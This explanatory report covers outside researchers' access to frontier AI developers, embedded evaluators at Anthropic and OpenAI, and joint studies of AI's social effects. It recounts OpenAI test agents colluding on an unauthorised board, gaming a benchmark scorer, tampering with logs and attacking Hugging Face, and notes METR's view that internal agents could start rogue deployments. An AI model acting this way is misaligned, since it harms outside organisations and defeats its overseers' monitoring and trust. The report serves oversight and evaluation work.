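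OpenAI's answers to the same survey include an example of openness. In May 2026 the company disclosed that, during training, it had accidentally graded the reasoning that some released models write out before they answer. Its researchers monitor this reasoning in the hope of catching bad intentions, but a model may learn to write what its trainers want to read if training rewards or punishes the reasoning. OpenAI said it had corrected the training process and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, though that finding rests on its own tests. Few people outside OpenAI could have discovered the mistake, and the disclosure helps other developers look for the same one.

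### When OpenAI's summer incidents became public

Dates offer another way to judge openness, because they show how long a company knew of a problem before others did. In 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage, the events ran as follows:

- 11 to 13 July: the attack took place.
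- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed it.
- 20 July: OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible.
- 26 August: OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published theirs.

The public learned of the attack four days before OpenAI connected it with its agents. Another 37 days passed before the detailed reports appeared. Some of that delay is easy to defend, since investigators needed time to establish what had happened and a hasty account might have helped other attackers. To OpenAI's credit, outside organisations also published their own findings on the same day.

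In late September, OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer, the Associated Press reported. Both incidents affected other organizations' computers, and Hugging Face could raise the alarm without OpenAI's help. If an agent misbehaves only within its developer's systems, there may be no outside victim to notice, and the developer decides whether to disclose the incident and its date.

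## What external researchers can study with the access they get

External researchers can look for problems that a developer has missed or kept quiet about, but what they can find depends on how much of the system they can access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, a researcher sees only a model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's inner workings, and white-box access adds all of them. Outside-the-box access covers source code, training data, the company's own test results and similar records.

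### From the chat window to the company's files

Anyone can test the public product. A researcher can use a chatbot as a teenager would, ask about extreme diets, and see what advice users get. But if the advice is bad, she can't tell whether the model, the company's hidden instructions or a filter caused it.

An external researcher can use a programming interface, which lets software send requests to a model automatically, to write her own instructions and run thousands of controlled comparisons. For example, she could submit one job application under 500 names to see whether the model's ratings vary with the applicant's apparent ethnicity. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, the ability to query a model and see its answers, because those answers are concrete evidence about the system. Auditors can also invent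 new test cases without knowing how the model works.

Black-box tests are much better at showing that a problem exists than at showing that it is absent. If a model gives a dangerous answer in one conversation in 10,000, a researcher who samples 1,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of seeing one. At that rate, a service that handles ten million conversations a day would produce about 1,000 dangerous answers daily.

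Some testers get a version that the developer hasn't trained to refuse requests, or permission to train the model further themselves. This lets them measure abilities that refusals would hide. A model that refuses every question about nerve agents may be able to answer in detail or hardly at all, and testers can find out by using a version without the refusals. But they have to test the public version to learn how easily an ordinary user could get around the refusals.

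With white-box access, researchers can read a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. They can look for a pattern that appears when the model recognises a test, suppress it, and see whether the model then behaves worse. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that white-box auditors can also mount stronger attacks, because they can calculate which changes to a prompt would most increase the chance of a harmful answer instead of guessing at phrasings. Researchers cannot learn from activations whether the company's staff had already seen the same weakness and ignored it.

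Researchers with access to a company's training records might find problems before the company discloses them. Such records could have revealed, for instance, that OpenAI had accidentally graded some models' written reasoning. Assessors working inside a company can also test safeguards that customers never encounter. METR published two such exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. In each, testers spent three weeks attacking the systems the company uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found new weaknesses. However, even complete company records won't show what happens to workers, such as bookkeepers, after their employers start using a model.

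Records and model access are most useful together, since an assessor with only documents can't run experiments. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) pairs them in three levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. It suggests the top level might suit models whose abilities have increased sharply, or cases where the release decision depends on the test.

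Access also has to come early enough. Developers have often given outside testers the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, objects to this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A company's staff may use a model long before its release, and the model could do serious damage in that time. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during development, so a test of the finished model could not have prevented the attack.

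### What companies offer

The most widely available help is a small amount of free API credit. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers up to $1,000, and Anthropic also gives credits to outside safety researchers. A $1,000 credit would barely cover one of Chen and colleagues' experiments with AI research agents, not including chip rental.

Anthropic's fellowship includes a stipend, computing funds and a mentor. The mentor provides expert help but may also steer the fellow towards questions that interest the company. OpenAI's $7.5 million contribution to the Alignment Project goes through a fund that OpenAI doesn't run, which gives researchers more independence from the company. Grants pay for people and chips, but a recipient still needs the developer's permission to read a closed model's activations.

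Developers reserve deeper access for a few organisations. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4. The tests of GPT-5 included cyberattacks, deception, planning laboratory work and working alone for long periods. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes access beyond the black box as "highly limited" and says third-party access is at the developer's discretion. Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors, so readers can't ask the assessors what they saw or check who funds them.

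A few chosen testers can learn things that customers can't. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared non-public information about their internal use of AI with METR for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which an AI system runs outside its developer's control. It didn't think the agents could make those deployments very hard to shut down, but expected this to change within months.

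Developers publish open-weight models for anyone to download, which removes many of the barriers to studying a model's internals. A university team can read the activations, train the model further and keep an unchanged copy so that others can repeat the work. This makes open-weight models useful for developing research methods. But a finding about one model is weaker evidence about another that was trained differently, and the team can't recreate the filters, hidden instructions and monitors around a closed product.

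Published weights also come without the company's internal records. Even for gpt-oss, the open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025, METR's review of the tests for dangerous capabilities depended on OpenAI sharing its methods. Requiring every developer to publish its weights would also make them available to attackers as well as researchers.

### Bans, changing models and safe harbours

A researcher who tests safeguards behaves much like someone trying to abuse the model. She may disguise a request for a bomb recipe in two hundred ways. A company's terms of service may forbid this, and its staff or software may close her account halfway through the study. She also has to consider whether the company could sue her.

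*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies make two voluntary promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who test its systems in good faith and follow established practice for reporting security flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not close their accounts for this work. Researchers need both, because a company that has promised only not to sue can still end a study by banning the person running it.

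The most important condition in Longpre and colleagues' proposal is that companies give up sole discretion over what counts as good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved that judgement to themselves, so they could make it after seeing whether a finding embarrassed them. OpenAI extended its legal promise that year to academic research on model safety, though the exact scope was unclear. Anthropic has paid invited researchers to find ways around its safeguards. Such a scheme protects people who look for the flaws the company has asked about, but it may not protect someone studying how a chatbot responds to lonely teenagers.

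In 2025 Longpre, Klyman and colleagues followed up with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which deals with what happens after a researcher finds a flaw. It proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports on a broad range of problems, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. The shared system matters because a phrase that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat its rivals' too. At present a researcher may have to contact each company separately, and some may have no suitable channel for receiving the report.

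Neither proposal stops a company from changing a model during a study. Suppose a researcher finds that a chatbot flatters users in 20% of conversations, and six weeks later the figure is 12%. The developer may have retrained the model, edited its hidden instructions or compressed the model to run more cheaply. Using a dated version of the model through a programming interface helps until the developer withdraws that version. The researcher can also repeat a fixed set of control questions every day, which would show roughly when the change happened but not what caused it.

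Researchers with special access may face one more obstacle, the company's right to approve or cut what they publish.

### Six days inside OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what external researchers can add in a short visit to a developer. Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in, but only OpenAI had the records of what its agents had written and done beforehand. The investigation's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

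The investigators found that about 1,200 agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym had been communicating through an unauthorised message board, though each was meant to work in isolation. Within four hours, the agents had developed a cheat that worked on the whole test, according to Greenblatt's summary (2026). They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting it, and also tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

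The reason for the attack affects what OpenAI should fix. If a human intruder had been directing the agents, better passwords might have been enough. When agents attack another company in pursuit of a test score, that points to faults in the test, the training and the monitoring. Outsiders could have guessed that the agents were pursuing a score, but they had no way to check.

The visits were too short for the amount of evidence. OpenAI first gave the investigators two days and later invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If the three investigators had divided these equally and worked eight hours a day for all six days, they would have had about seven seconds for each.

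The investigators therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. Greenblatt said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The original records could also be misleading, since noze reports that the investigators found spoofing in 7% of the transcripts they examined. They had fewer complaints about publication, and said that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

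### METR's team at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised longer and deeper access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company would bring in embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors working inside a company with nearly the same access as its staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same.

Anthropic had begun giving METR this access by 15 October, when it published *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have desks, company laptops and internal tools roughly like those Anthropic's own risk assessors have. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

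The six independent evaluators at Anthropic can't see some material, including customer data, confidential exchanges with lawyers and details of model architecture, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic worries that architecture details could leak because evaluators may also work for its rivals, though it says it will generally try to share them when the stakes justify it. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic may require cuts only in categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive.

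UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators. METR is so far the only organisation in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without approval. Those in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Readers who see that "independent evaluators" reviewed a model therefore need to know which tier those evaluators were in.

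Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank regulators stationing examiners inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that regulators have legal power to be there, while METR was invited, much like the academics in Meta's election study.

A separate METR project shows how much can depend on publication terms. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and let it interview staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI.

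Employees using the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. The two figures measure different things over different periods, but the gap between them is a good reason to let evaluators see records as well as interview people.

METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

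This work began before the embedded programme, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, but readers can't weigh them without seeing the evidence. METR could at least publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Under the embedded team's terms, Anthropic could redact only information that fell into one of the agreed categories.

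### OpenAI's four pilots

Before choosing its assessors, OpenAI published principles for outside assessments. These included time for the company to fix problems before publication, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. On 16 November it named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research will study whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
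- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward.
- Goodfire, which studies models' inner workings, will help to monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out terms that can be compared with METR's at Anthropic. The terms also appear in thezvi's commentary on both, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

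| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Models and records | Tools close to those of the company's risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, with selected tests and transcripts |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages it | Pre-approved staff, and others once OpenAI knows | Pre-approved researchers |
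| Publication | No company veto, and cuts only in fixed categories | Two reports, with cuts to confidential information but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | No results on internal-only models, and possible cuts to other non-public information |

OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs but does not otherwise pay it. Transluce will publicly report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It also cannot publish results about internal-only models. This is a serious limit, because the public could learn that a released model behaves well without learning that its unreleased successor behaves badly.

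Apollo faces a different restriction when it publishes what people tell it. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a weekend, Apollo can publish this only after establishing it independently, for example from logs, or getting formal confirmation from OpenAI. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can only say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also stops Apollo from publishing true statements that OpenAI won't confirm and no other record supports.

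Critics say the pilots fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees (HeadTopics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Access to Slack matters because assessors can't request records about a problem they don't know exists.

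According to thezvi, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also called the pilots a retreat from Altman's promise. All three had been closely involved with METR's August investigation. They may hold a grudge, but they know how the company handles such requests. Thezvi reports that OpenAI ostensibly fired them for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were fair, current employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

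OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. The pilots will still give outsiders evidence that no public test could produce, such as how a model's behaviour changed during training. On paper, though, METR has much broader access at Anthropic than any of the four organisations at OpenAI.

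Transluce's six weeks of work were due to begin in early December 2026, so they would run into January. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to do a longer assessment in early 2027, which would include how test results inform decisions to release a model. As thezvi points out, none of the four current pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

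## Studying effects on society with data that others hold

An assessor couldn't tell from a developer's files, even with access to all of them, who lost a job, learned less or believed a falsehood. Other organizations hold relevant data: payroll firms have employment records, schools have exam marks, health services have admissions records, and internet platforms can follow a false story from one account to the next.

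Logs can even lead a developer to conclude the opposite of the truth. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, some of whom practised mathematics with a chatbot based on GPT-4. Students with an ordinary version of the chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse in a later exam that everyone took without a chatbot. A developer with only the logs would have seen the correct practice answers but not the exam results.

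One developer's logs also cover only its own product, so a worker who switches to a rival's chatbot seems to have stopped using AI.

### A joint study, step by step

Suppose a developer and a payroll firm want to find out whether chatbots are reducing the hiring of young people. They need a question narrow enough to answer with their data. They might ask whether employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell further between 2024 and 2026 in occupations where users hand whole tasks to the chatbot than in other occupations.

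The developer and the payroll firm then need something that both sets of records contain. Matching people by name or email address would be most informative, but each organisation would learn things about individuals that it should not know. Matching by occupation is safer because neither organisation sends the other any individual's record. For each occupation, the developer estimates how often users hand over the whole of a typical task, and the payroll firm counts the young workers.

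In this invented table, the true figures come first and the figures the partners would release are in brackets.

| Occupation | Conversations that hand over a whole task | Young workers, 2024 | Young workers, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers | 60% | 4,000 (4,007) | 3,400 (3,391) | −15.0% (−15.4%) |
| Translators | 55% | 1,000 (988) | 860 (874) | −14.0% (−11.5%) |
| Receptionists | 20% | 5,000 (5,004) | 4,900 (4,893) | −2.0% (−2.2%) |
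| Electricians | 5% | 6,000 (5,991) | 6,060 (6,068) | +1.0% (+1.3%) |
| Piano tuners | 30% | 12 (dropped) | 9 (dropped) | −25.0% (dropped) |

The partners leave out piano tuners because anyone who knew the trade could guess which three people had left it. They base this decision on public employment statistics, because a rule that used the private counts would reveal something about those counts.

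Large groups need protection too. Someone who already knew about 3,999 of the 4,000 bookkeepers could work out the last one from an exact total. That is an extreme case, but organisations publish many tables, and an attacker could single someone out by subtracting one from another. The payroll firm therefore adds a random number to each count.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a release can reveal about one person. It ensures that adding or removing anyone's record changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, where the partners choose ε in advance. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise. In the example, each worker can change one count per year by 1, for a total of 2 across the two years. The standard method adds noise with an average size of 2/ε to each count, so with ε = 0.2 the counts are off by 10 on average. Including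 a particular bookkeeper in the data then makes any given published table at most about 22% more likely (e^0.2 ≈ 1.22). The developer would protect its percentages in a similar way, after capping how much any one user could contribute.

An error of 10 barely changes the bookkeepers' result, but it moves the translators' by 2.5 points and would have made the piano tuners' meaningless. Pooling occupations reduces the effect of the noise. In the released figures, young employment fell by 14.6% in the two occupations above 50% and by 0.3% in the two below, a gap of 14.3 points. Without noise, the gap would have been 14.4 points.

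To answer some questions, such as whether the employers that bought the chatbot were the ones that stopped hiring, the partners would have to match their records employer by employer. They could put both sets of records in a secure facility, where analysts run approved code and take out only results that someone has checked. Or they could use secure computation, which produces a joint result without any party seeing another's records.

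A simple form of secure computation splits each number into two parts that add up to it. Suppose two payroll firms handle pay for the 4,000 bookkeepers, one for 2,600 and the other for 1,400, and neither wants to reveal its count. Two independent organisations each run a computer. The larger firm picks a random number, say 7,310, and sends it to computer A, then sends the difference, −4,710, to computer B. The smaller firm sends −2,150 to A and 3,550 to B. Computer A adds the numbers it received and gets 5,160, and B gets −1,160, which add up to 4,000. Real systems draw from a far larger range of numbers, so that neither computer can infer anything from the parts it receives. The method hides each firm's count, but the total can still reveal information about a person, so the partners would add noise to the total as well.

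The partners should register the age group, the dates, the occupations and the 50% line before anyone sees a result. Otherwise an analyst could try workers under 25, under 27 and under 30 and report whichever gap suited her employer. Finally, they should publish the code so that anyone can rerun the last step on the released table and another payroll firm can run the whole analysis on its own records. The second check is better because it could expose a fault in the first firm's data.

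### What developers have learned from their own logs

Developers have good and bad reasons for not publishing even their own half of such a table. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) mention users' privacy, the distress that reading conversations can cause staff, the millions of messages a day, and competitive pressure not to reveal who the customers are. In the Clio system, which Anthropic built and now calls Anthropic Insights, an AI model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. The software groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. A model then writes a title and description for each remaining group, and a last automated check removes groups whose descriptions still contain private information.

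To test Clio's accuracy, Anthropic's team wrote 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, the team found no private information in the final descriptions. Clio is also cheap to run, at about $49 for 100,000 conversations.

Anthropic's Economic Index uses Clio to study how people use AI for work. In the first edition, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), Handa, Tamkin and colleagues matched more than four million conversations to a public US government list of occupations and their tasks. Software development and writing made up almost half of use. Users worked with the model in 57% of cases, for instance by revising a draft together, and handed the task over to it in 43%.

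Anthropic held all of this data. It published the totals for each task, so anyone can redo the sums, but outsiders couldn't check how the software had sorted the conversations. The index also describes tasks rather than the people doing them, so a retired teacher who asks for help with a spreadsheet adds to the total for an office job she has never held.

OpenAI came closer to a joint study. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used software to classify about 1.1 million conversations without any person reading them. By mid-2025, more than 70% of messages from consumer accounts were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier. To learn who used ChatGPT for work, the researchers linked the usage records of about 130,000 users to employment information from an outside vendor. They did this in a clean room, a secure computing environment, and reported results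 only for groups of at least 100 people. Among users in computing jobs, 57% of messages were about work, compared with 40% among those in non-professional jobs.

The clean room shows that a developer can combine its logs with someone else's records for individual users without publishing anything about those users. The vendor's data covered people's jobs, but the researchers didn't use it to track whether people kept those jobs. Outsiders also couldn't repeat the analysis. Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the study, later left OpenAI with a warning about the tension between analysis and advocacy.

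### Asking the users

When no organisation records an outcome, researchers can ask people about it. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab did so in March 2025 in two linked studies of emotional use.

In one study, OpenAI automatically checked more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional content and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. In the other, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They then used questionnaires to measure loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

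People who used the chatbot more each day did worse on all four measures. The researchers randomised the kind of chat but let participants choose how long to talk, so heavy use may have made people lonely, or lonely people may have talked for longer. A trial that also randomised a daily time limit could separate the two explanations. MIT's researchers had the questionnaires and the trial conversations, but only OpenAI had the logs of its ordinary users. Another university could repeat the trial with its own volunteers, but it would need OpenAI's help to repeat the study of those logs.

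Anthropic's privacy terms for Anthropic Interviewer, which uses Claude to interview people, let the company combine a participant's answers with aggregated summaries of how that person uses Claude. Anthropic may also share interview data with outside researchers, depending on what the participant has agreed to.

### Young workers and payroll records

The best-known joint study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), concerns jobs. The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could speed up. From late 2022 to July 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 6% in the most exposed occupations, while employment of older workers in the same occupations rose by 6% to 9%. After allowing for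 changes at each employer, they estimated that employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed.

They also matched the payroll records with Anthropic's Economic Index by occupation, as in the invented table. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly handed tasks over to Claude, with no similar fall where users mostly worked alongside it. Neither ADP nor Anthropic could have discovered this from its own records.

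Whether AI caused the fall is still disputed. Critics point out that American interest rates rose sharply from 2022, a tax change that year made software research more expensive, and technology companies had overhired during the pandemic. The fall also began soon after ChatGPT's launch, before many employers could have reorganised their work around it.

The economists account for other causes mainly by comparing workers in the same firm in the same month. If high interest rates make a bank cut all its junior staff by a tenth, the comparison removes that effect. They also found the pattern when they left out technology firms and computing jobs. But a bank short of money might cut junior analysts before junior cashiers for reasons unrelated to AI, and in the comparison those cuts would look like an effect of AI.

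Evidence from Denmark points the other way. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in eleven exposed occupations on whether they used chatbots, and linked the answers to government records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, they could rule out average effects on pay or hours larger than 1%. They knew which workers used chatbots, while the Stanford team had to infer use from occupation. But a survey of employed people is poorly suited to finding people who were never hired.

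Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen updated their study in August 2026 and found that young workers' employment in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", so they and their critics agree that AI has not displaced workers on a large scale across the labour market. The longer the gap lasts after the effects of interest rates and pandemic hiring have faded, the harder it is to attribute to them, although that doesn't prove AI is responsible.

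Outsiders can check only part of this work. Anyone can download Anthropic's figures, but ADP's records are private, and public surveys include too few young people in any one occupation to replace them. Studies that use Danish records are easier to check, because other approved researchers can apply to the national statistics office to use the same records.

The most useful evidence for settling the dispute would be records of which employers use AI, what they use it for and when they started. Developers and cloud companies hold these records for their business customers but seldom study them in a form that others can match with payrolls. Tamkin and colleagues left business customers out of their published results. Anthropic has since reported on a sample of business traffic, but by task rather than by customer. Matching the records with payrolls for each employer, in a secure facility, could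 show whether a firm's hiring fell after it adopted AI or had already fallen.

### The promise made in New Delhi

On 19 February 2026, at that year's global AI summit, India's government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, in which developers promised to publish some of this usage data. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) lists as signatories Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket.

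One of the two commitments is about testing models in more languages. Under the other, companies will work to improve analysis of how people around the world use AI "for economic purposes". According to The Indian Express' *At India AI Summit, tech cos pledge to evaluate AI*, they pledged to publish "statistical insights" from usage data that has been anonymised, aggregated and sorted into categories. They will do this either themselves or through international projects before the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

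Mint's *AI Summit* (2026) describes the aim as a baseline for tracking AI adoption over time and across regions, which governments could use to plan for education and changes in employment. The deadline makes this voluntary commitment easier to check than the 2023 promise to prioritise research. But a company could meet the commitment by publishing a single page of percentages, without letting outsiders investigate their own questions. The commitment's economic focus also leaves out effects on loneliness, learning and false beliefs.

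The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through channels such as the OECD's Hiroshima framework, but this may not help readers compare them. Brookings, a Washington think tank, studied the framework's first round and found that its format limited comparison between submissions. If one company counts conversations and another counts users, their percentages aren't comparable. The timing is also a problem, because the OECD will base its next review on reports received by 1 September 2026, months before the Geneva deadline.

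OpenAI and Anthropic have both published usage data. In the same month as the summit, OpenAI launched Signals, a public data-sharing programme, with *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026). The company wants Signals to show changes in AI use before official statistics can. In November, Anthropic released a study of 207,049 Claude sessions by researchers, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) summarises. Data analysis made up 33.7% of the sessions, but the scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important, so the logs alone would not have shown their priorities.

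### Letting outsiders ask the questions

Anthropic's most unusual step was a pilot in which outsiders designed the studies. Anthropic conceded in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that AI companies' analyses often answer the companies' own questions. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR wrote questions for Anthropic's software, Anthropic Insights. Anthropic ran the software and gave the teams the results to analyse. It sampled about 250,000 Claude conversations each for Stanford and Oxford, and about 250,000 sessions with its coding tool for METR. METR's sample spanned the release of a new model, so METR could compare use before and after. Anthropic also published the aggregate data.

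This arrangement addresses much of the worry about who chooses the categories, a choice that can determine the result. In OpenAI's ChatGPT study, conversations about relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9% of the total. But if someone asks for a recipe every evening because she has nobody to eat with, her conversations would count as cooking. A researcher studying loneliness might prefer to sort conversations by time of day, length and how often the same person returns.

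Anthropic still kept a good deal of control. It paid for the runs and left out business customers, and its staff reviewed every group description by hand before passing it on. Reviewing for privacy is sensible, but it also gives the company a chance to remove something embarrassing. Anthropic could reduce the suspicion that it did so by publishing how many descriptions it removed and why. As in Meta's 2020 election study, the outsiders never held the raw data, so a mistake in the company's software would have affected all three teams.

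### Whether grouping protects people

More outside access also creates more ways to attack users' privacy. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested a local copy of Clio on invented medical conversations. Their simulated attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and added conversations written to make the software describe the target's conversation in its summary. The attacker could recover the target's disease in up to 65% of cases and was almost never wrong when naming one. A minimum group size gives little protection when the attacker has written most of the conversations in the group.

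The result doesn't mean that 65% of Claude's users are at risk, because Anthropic analyses only a sample of a very large number of conversations. A real attacker might have to add millions of conversations to get any into the sample, and the attack succeeded less often as the data grew. Anthropic questioned how feasible the attack was but accepted that attacks like it posed a risk. The people it hired to attack the pilot's data couldn't identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit overlooked attackers who learn a study's design from the researchers running it, and more people will know these designs as Anthropic admits more researchers. They want formal guarantees such as differential privacy.

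Tamkin and colleagues found such guarantees hard to apply to written descriptions. Counts are much easier to protect, as the example of the bookkeepers shows. So although free text needs careful handling to protect privacy, privacy is a weak excuse for refusing to release a table of occupations.

### Harms that averages hide

Privacy rules and averages can both hide rare harms. If a developer discards groups of fewer than 50 conversations, researchers studying a sample of 250,000 conversations can't detect any pattern that occurs in less than 0.02% of them. On a service with ten million daily conversations, such a pattern could occur almost 2,000 times a day.

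Some published figures are already near this limit. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.002% of them, or about five conversations, contained requests that broke the company's election rules. With so few, chance could plausibly have produced two or nine instead, so the true rate might be about half the published one or nearly double it. The figure also measures only what people asked for, not whether anyone read the result and believed it.

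The same limit applies to more serious harms. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that was roughly 1.2 million people. OpenAI could see what these users wrote, but only families and health services would know what happened to most of them afterward.

It is better to study rare harms by starting with people who have had the bad outcome. If chatbot use seriously harms one user in 10,000, a survey of 4,000 users will probably include no cases. A hospital that treats people in crisis could instead ask 200 patients about their chatbot use and compare their answers with those of 200 similar people who aren't in crisis. With participants' consent, researchers could also read their conversations. Users can export their own history from ChatGPT and Claude, so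 such a study could begin without a developer's permission.

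## Company rules and shared institutions that make research reliable

Most research on frontier models depends on what developers choose to fund, publish and open to others. A developer can limit its own discretion over these choices by adopting rules before it knows what a study will find. Medicine and aviation have used such rules for decades, and a few AI companies have begun to try them.

### Keeping safety research supplied

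OpenAI's Superalignment team was reportedly short of chips for months, and outsiders heard about it only after the team's leaders resigned. If a company regularly published the share of its computing power that went to safety, outsiders could notice such a shortage much sooner.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development during one week in July, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. For research driven by AI itself, the share was about 12%. Anthropic called these estimates conservative and said that some safety research depends more on people than on computing power.

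The 6% is a share of computing power excluding what is used to serve customers, so it can't be compared directly with a share of the total. Gan's illustrative company, which uses 5% of all its computing power for safety and 50% for capabilities, would report about 9% on Anthropic's measure (5 ÷ 55). A single week is also a short sample, and Anthropic chose which week to report.

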